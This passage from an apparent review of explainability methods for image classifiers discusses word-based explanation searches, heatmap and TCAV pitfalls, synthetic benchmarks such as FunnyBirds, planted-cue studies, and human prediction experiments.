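The researchers also compared prompts on 30 classes, half annotated as relying on spurious features and half on features of the object. For the classes relying on object features, DEXTER's prompts activated the class in about 88% of pictures, compared with 86% for the class name alone. For those relying on spurious features, the figures were 63% and 43%. The search therefore helps most when the class name does not describe what the classifier responds to. The results varied widely between classes.

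To check that the summaries were not invented, the researchers added the most prominent cue from each report to the image generator's prompt and found that the classifier's response increased. This is a real intervention, which many written explanations lack. But adding a word to a prompt can change more than one thing in the picture. Adding "snow", for example, may also produce thicker coats, paler light or a different breed of dog.

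People's ratings are weaker evidence. Participants gave an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 to reports on classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Some of these classifiers were trained on data with an imbalance between men and women. The participants knew in advance which biases the data contained, so a report could earn a high rating by matching what they had been told.

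DEXTER needs access to the classifier's weights, which companies often keep private. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that the classifier returns. An image generator makes an image from a description, and the program records whether the target class has become more or less probable. One language model then suggests how to change the description, and a second rewrites it. The cycle runs up to 1,000 times. The program also makes a separate image from each word in the successful descriptions, and keeps the five words whose images give the highest probabilities.

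The evaluation measured how close these words were in meaning to the class names. Random words scored 0.03. For ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and DEXTER 0.47, and for a vision transformer they scored 0.49 and 0.34. Closeness to the correct label is a doubtful measure of a good explanation. If a classifier recognises dog sleds by snow and huskies, then "snow" and "husky" are the right words, but "sled" would score higher. The measure therefore favours plausible explanations over ones that faithfully describe a shortcut.

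A second test compared the words with captions of the training images. A word like "snow" can score well on this test if snow is common in those images, whether or not the classifier uses it. UNBOX again scored higher than DEXTER (0.63 against 0.49 on ResNet-50).

Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land and water backgrounds, allows a better test because the shortcut was put there deliberately and is known. UNBOX started from "a picture of a bird" and produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. For this task, it collected the most frequent words in captions of high-scoring pictures. However, an image generator will often draw a songbird on a branch and a duck on water regardless of how the classifier scores the pictures. The frequency of "branch" therefore cannot show that the branch raised the score without a comparison with pictures that did not score highly.

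The researchers then used the words to find training photographs with an unusual background and retrained the classifier to do well on them too. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.6% with UNBOX's words and 90.5% with DEXTER's, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. A method given the true combinations reached 89.9%. The words were therefore good enough to correct this shortcut, even if they do not fully describe what the classifier relied on.

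Both methods can find only cues that a word can evoke and an image generator can draw. They can find snow, water and lipstick, but not the faint patterns in the relabelling experiment. They would also miss a preference for a certain curve or for fur of a certain coarseness, unless some word happened to make the generator draw it. A search through words always returns words, so the result is not evidence that the network's important features have names.

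### When the name is wrong

An explanation can also name something that isn't in the image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studied heatmaps for CLIP and similar models. A user can request a heatmap for any word, and for a photograph of a dog, the heatmap for "cat" often highlights the dog.

The researchers trace this to the way the model represents words. It turns each word into a list of numbers of length 1, which can be treated as a direction. The directions for "dog" and "cat" overlap, because the two words have much in common. If θ is the angle between them, the direction for "cat" consists of cos θ times the direction for "dog" plus a remainder at right angles to it. Many heatmap methods are linear in the word's direction, at least approximately, so the maps combine in the same way:

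map for "cat" = cos θ × (map for "dog") + (map for the remainder).

In the model examined, cos θ averaged 0.59 across the 499,500 possible pairs of ImageNet class names and was never zero. For a typical pair, the heatmap for the absent object would therefore include the heatmap for the present one at 59% of its strength. Programs usually rescale the colours of each heatmap to its own maximum, which would hide even this difference in strength.

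To fix this, Bilgiç and colleagues take the direction for "cat" and remove everything it shares with a list of distracting words, such as "dog", before making the map. The map then responds only to what distinguishes cats from the things on the list.

The original map may not have been wrong. CLIP gives a dog a higher score for "cat" than it would give a teapot, and the pixels that show the dog are responsible, so a map that highlights the dog describes that score faithfully. The mistake is to read the map as showing where the cat is. The corrected map is easier to read, but it explains the score for an altered word that the model does not use when it labels the photograph. A user who wants to know why the model preferred "dog" to "cat" would need a map of the difference between the two scores.

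The study concerns models that compare images with text, but the same geometry affects concept directions in ordinary CNNs. Suppose that the slopes of a class score all point along the direction for "spotted", u, with strength s, so that g = s × u. For another concept with direction v, TCAV calculates

g · v = s × (u · v) = s × cos θ.

If the direction for "black and white" overlaps with the direction for "spotted" by 0.3, the result is 0.3s, which is positive for every photograph. Both concepts then get a TCAV score of 100%, although the class score depends only on spots. Some overlap is likely because pictures of spotted things are often black and white. A user who tested only "black and white" would get a score of 100% for a concept that doesn't affect the class score, and could discover the mistake only by testing the network on brown spots and black-and-white stripes.

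## What must an explanation show to bridge the gap, and how can it be tested?

Even a correct heatmap or TCAV score can mislead people about what a network used. To prevent such mistakes, an explanation of a label should answer six questions:

1. Where in the image is the evidence?
2. Which property of that place matters, such as its colour, texture or outline?
3. Does the arrangement of the parts matter?
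4. How much does the output change when someone changes the feature and nothing else?
5. How much of the prediction do the named concepts leave unexplained?
6. Can someone who has studied the explanations predict the network's answers to new images?

### Why location is not enough

Location is the easiest of these to report, and it is sometimes enough. Most students understood the husky classifier once they saw that it had relied on the snow. But location does not help when several properties are in the same part of the image, as the outline and the coat were for the two cow classifiers. To separate them, an experimenter has to change one property and keep the rest. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes artificial image pairs made for this purpose. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted while its identity, pose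 and background stay the same. If a network's answer differs between the two images, the breast pattern is responsible, provided the image generator changed nothing else.

An explanation should say separately whether the network uses the arrangement of parts, because a list of parts seems to imply that it does. Someone who reads that a network found a head, four legs and a tail will imagine an animal, but a standard ResNet-50 might give a heap of these parts the same label. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) presents rules that explain how a ResNet-50 recognises the bee-eater, a kind of bird, and some of them include relations between parts. But nearly every photographed bird has its beak on its head, so a rule with this relation would fit the photographs whether or not the network used it. Testing the rule would require moving the beak in the images and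 checking whether the network's output changes.

The same reasoning applies to any feature that usually accompanies a label. Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rank explanations on a "ladder" borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, P(y | x), the probability of an output y when we observe a feature x. The next is intervention, P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when we set x ourselves. Suppose a network recognises sheep by their wool and ignores grass. If most pictures with grass show sheep, P(sheep | grass) is high, but putting grass behind other animals does not make the network more likely to output "sheep". Neto and colleagues place heatmaps on the lowest rung because they show where the evidence is but not, for example, whether its colour mattered.

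An explanation should also state what it fails to account for, because the network may be using patterns that nobody can see or name. Each bee-eater rule comes with the share of test images it explains. This share is useful, but it only counts images, and a rule can fit an image whose score depends mostly on something else.

Finally, an explanation can be accurate and still be useless to its reader. A list of all the network's weights would determine every answer it gives, but nobody could work out the answers by reading it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore say that people understand a network's rules if they can use them to predict its output.

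### A worked explanation

Suppose a network labels a photograph "sheep", scoring it 6.0 points above the runner-up, "goat". An experimenter edits the photograph in several ways and measures this margin after each edit.

| Change to the photograph | Remaining margin | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0 |
| Wool replaced with a smooth grey surface | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Pasture replaced with a plain wall | 4.5 | 1.5 |
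| Head, legs and body rearranged | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| All three changes together | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Made separately, the changes lower the margin by a total of 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 points. Making them all at once lowers it by 5.8, so 0.3 points come from interaction. For example, the pasture may matter more when there is no wool. The experimenter could look for the pair responsible by making two changes at a time, which requires three more images. With ten features, testing every combination would require 1,023 images. The last 0.2 points of the margin remain unexplained.

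A user could then read the following:

> The network preferred "sheep" to "goat" mainly because of the woolly texture on the animal's back and sides. Replacing that texture removed 3.5 points of the 6.0-point gap between the two labels. Replacing the pasture removed 1.5. Rearranging the head, legs and body removed only 0.5, so the network may still label a jumbled sheep "sheep". Another 0.3 points depend on combinations of these features, and 0.2 are unexplained. The network is likely to make more mistakes on shorn sheep indoors and on woolly goats in a pasture.

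The last sentence is a prediction, and one photograph cannot establish it. Without the wool and the pasture, "sheep" would probably still win by up to a point in this photograph, but it might lose in a less clear one. The experimenter would have to test the prediction on new pictures of shorn sheep and woolly goats.

A small remainder means that the named features account for nearly all of the margin, but it can be misleading because other features may be cancelling each other out. For example, if an invisible pattern added 2.0 points to "sheep" and the animal's colour added 1.8 to "goat", the remainder would still be 0.2. The figures also depend on the replacement. Goat hair would probably lower the margin more than a smooth grey surface does, because it would also raise the score for "goat".

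### When the edited image is unfamiliar

The network has never processed a smooth grey sheep, so part of the 3.5-point fall may be due to the unfamiliar image. *Tell me why* (2025) raises this problem for tests that delete pixels, since the deletions make the test images unlike the training images and can distort the result.

An experiment in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The researchers added a bright pixel to the corner of test images from one class. The training images had no such pixel, so the researchers treated any importance assigned to it as an error in the explanation. Several explanation methods highlighted the corner. But one of the four methods compared was occlusion, and if an occlusion map highlights the corner, the network must have responded to the pixel, even though it had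 never learned to use it.

A control edit can help separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of editing the image. In the sheep example, the experimenter could replace the wool with wool from another sheep. If that lowers the margin by 0.8, then about 0.8 of the original 3.5-point drop comes from the editing and only about 2.7 from losing the wool. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of control when they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class.

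Another solution is to retrain the network on edited images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Colin and colleagues mention a test that does this after each round of deletions. However, the retrained network may have learned to rely on whatever the deletions left behind, so the result may not apply to the original network.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) trains networks on 50,000 computer-generated images of birds, including birds with missing parts. Removing a part during testing therefore produces the kind of image the networks were trained on. The birds have five removable parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The available designs allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 combinations, of which 50 serve as species. If a bird has no beak, every species that matches its other parts counts as correct.

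The program removes one part at a time and records how far the class score falls. It then compares these falls with the importance that the explanation assigns to each part:

correctness = 1/2 + (1 / 2N) × Σₙ ρₙ,

where N is the number of images and ρₙ is the rank correlation for image n, which is 1 if the explanation puts the parts in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. If the explanation swaps the two most important of the five parts and gets the rest right, ρ is 0.9, which corresponds to a correctness of 0.95. A random order averages 0.5. Further checks remove all the parts marked as important, which should change the answer, or keep only those parts, which should not.

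The researchers tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and all of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show how important each one was. General-purpose methods consistently scored better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. Their ranking also changed between networks, so a method that works well on one network may not work well on another.

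BagNet, which cannot relate distant parts of an image to one another, was the easiest network to explain, with the highest overall score. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is because it processes small areas more independently, which suits a heatmap.

ProtoPNet compares patches of an image with learned examples. Of 1,000 patches examined, only 510 overlapped the same part of the bird as the example they supposedly resembled. About 26% overlapped no part, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, so they could hardly show which part mattered.

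FunnyBirds tests whether an explanation identifies the right parts and weights them correctly. It does not test whether the explanation identifies which property of a part matters, because removing a red, hooked beak removes its colour and shape together. It also does not test arrangement, since the parts are always in their proper places. Removing one part at a time ignores interactions between parts, as the researchers acknowledge. A network trained on incomplete birds may also rely on more parts than an ordinary network does.

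Researchers still use the dataset to evaluate new heatmap methods, including the one in *ConEx* (2026). *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers artificial lung nodules with adjustable attributes, but warns that results on them do not transfer directly to real medical images.

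### Classifiers with a planted cue

Researchers can also test explanations on ordinary images by planting a cue themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often its answer switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time. A normal network switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

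When the tag was present, heatmaps highlighted it for both the flawed networks and the normal ones, so the highlighting was not evidence that a network used the tag. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, simple maps of how steeply the network's output changes with each pixel averaged 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not.

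In a second study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
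| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. TCAV has an advantage here because a user must choose the cue as a concept to test, so the cue appears by name in the result. People who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores without a warning still rated the flawed network one point lower than the normal one, but their median rating of 3 for it was not a rejection.

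*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may detect unknown cues. However, a person looking at a few explanations might miss a difference that a score can detect.

A network can also make a mistake because a planted cue is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images, then labelled a sheep without the patch "cow". A Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not reveal that the missing patch caused the error. The researchers found the cause by identifying the training image that most influenced the answer and mapping which of its pixels mattered.

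### Can people predict the network's answers?

The prediction study by Colin and colleagues had 1,150 participants. They first saw images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps, because a heatmap could reveal the answer without helping anyone understand it. Each person completed three rounds, each with five images to learn from and seven to predict. One group saw maps unrelated to the network, to check whether any coloured map would help.

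In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by their background. In the second, a network distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples were mistakes. Each score in the table is people's accuracy over all three rounds divided by the accuracy of those who saw no explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

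| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map of the score's slopes | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies. In the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. None of the six methods in the study helped with the foxes. The researchers suspect that the maps highlighted similar body parts in both species, so people learned that the ears mattered but not whether the network responded to pointed or rounded ones. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But the three tasks also differed in other ways, and the fox task used only one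 pair of classes.

Methods that scored well on a standard test of faithfulness were no more useful to people than lower-scoring methods, and perhaps slightly less useful. Faithfulness may still matter. The test deletes pixels, which creates unfamiliar images that may distort the scores, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap would show only location.

Some researchers replace the human participants with language models to save time and money. *ConSim* (2025) asks language models to predict a classifier's answers from concept-based explanations. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations, and a correct prediction then does not show that the explanation helped. Human studies need not be very expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50.

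### Faithful or plausible?

A faithful explanation will look implausible if the network's reasons are ones people would reject. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of the ImageNet class "space bar". If a classifier associates this class with someone typing, "typing at a keyboard" is a faithful description, though a poor definition of a space bar.

Some tests reward plausibility by design. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (2024) scores heatmaps by their overlap with object parts that people have outlined, so a heatmap that correctly revealed a reliance on grass in the background would score badly. On ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's median score was 0.61 and VGG-16's was 0.39. The difference could mean that ResNet-50 uses more of the object, or that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are less accurate for VGG-16.

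Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), starts from the finding that heatmaps help people notice simple biases but not understand more complex cases. He considers two remedies. One is to explain what the network detects as well as where, which would require people to learn the cues it uses. The other is to change the network so that it uses cues people already know.

The leaf task suggests that people can learn to recognize some of the features a network uses. The participants were not botanists, and the heatmaps could draw their attention to features such as veins and leaf edges. The benefit was modest. In the last round, the groups with heatmaps predicted between 79.5% and 86.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 78.6% for the group without. Fel's thesis also presents CRAFT, a method that automatically extracts concepts from a trained network and estimates how important each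 one is. People could then learn these concepts from examples, even if the concepts have no names yet, unless the patterns are too faint to see.

### Training networks to look where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested the second remedy in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using maps from an online game called ClickMe. Players revealed the parts of a photograph that they thought would help a partner recognise the object. The maps cover 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

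The researchers first compared these maps with maps from 84 existing networks, which they computed from the slope of the class score at each pixel. A similarity of 100% meant that a network's maps agreed with people's maps as well as people's maps agreed with one another. The best network reached only 38%. More accurate networks tended to score lower, and ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22%. Only half of the networks did better than a single average of the human maps, used for every photograph.

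*Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* found the opposite trend, with more overlap in more accurate networks. But it compared only four networks on ImageNet photographs, used Grad-CAM, and measured overlap with outlined parts instead of the places people chose.

Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with an additional term in the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ⁺ − Hᵢ⁺‖,

where M is the network's map, H is the human map, and i runs over versions of the maps from fine to coarse. The plus sign means that the program puts both maps on the same scale and keeps only their above-average values, and λ sets how much the difference counts. The full loss also includes a common penalty on large weights.

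Training a vision transformer this way raised its agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. The fourth network, EfficientNetB0, agreed with people much more than before but was hardly more accurate. At least for these networks, using more human-like regions did not reduce accuracy.

To test whether networks also use these regions as people do, the researchers showed 199 people photographs in which only some of the most important pixels were visible, from 1% to all of them. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the photograph contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although its training had not required this.

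That result is encouraging, but among the networks that weren't retrained, the closest to people on this test was a BagNet limited to patches 33 pixels wide. A network can therefore do well on the test without using the arrangement of large parts. The human maps also have a weakness, because ClickMe players were partnered with VGG16 rather than a person and may have learned to reveal whatever helped a CNN.

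Neither test shows whether the retrained networks now recognise a sheep by its head and legs or still by its wool. To find out, researchers could replace the wool and rearrange the parts in the same photographs, then compare how these edits change the margin before and after retraining.
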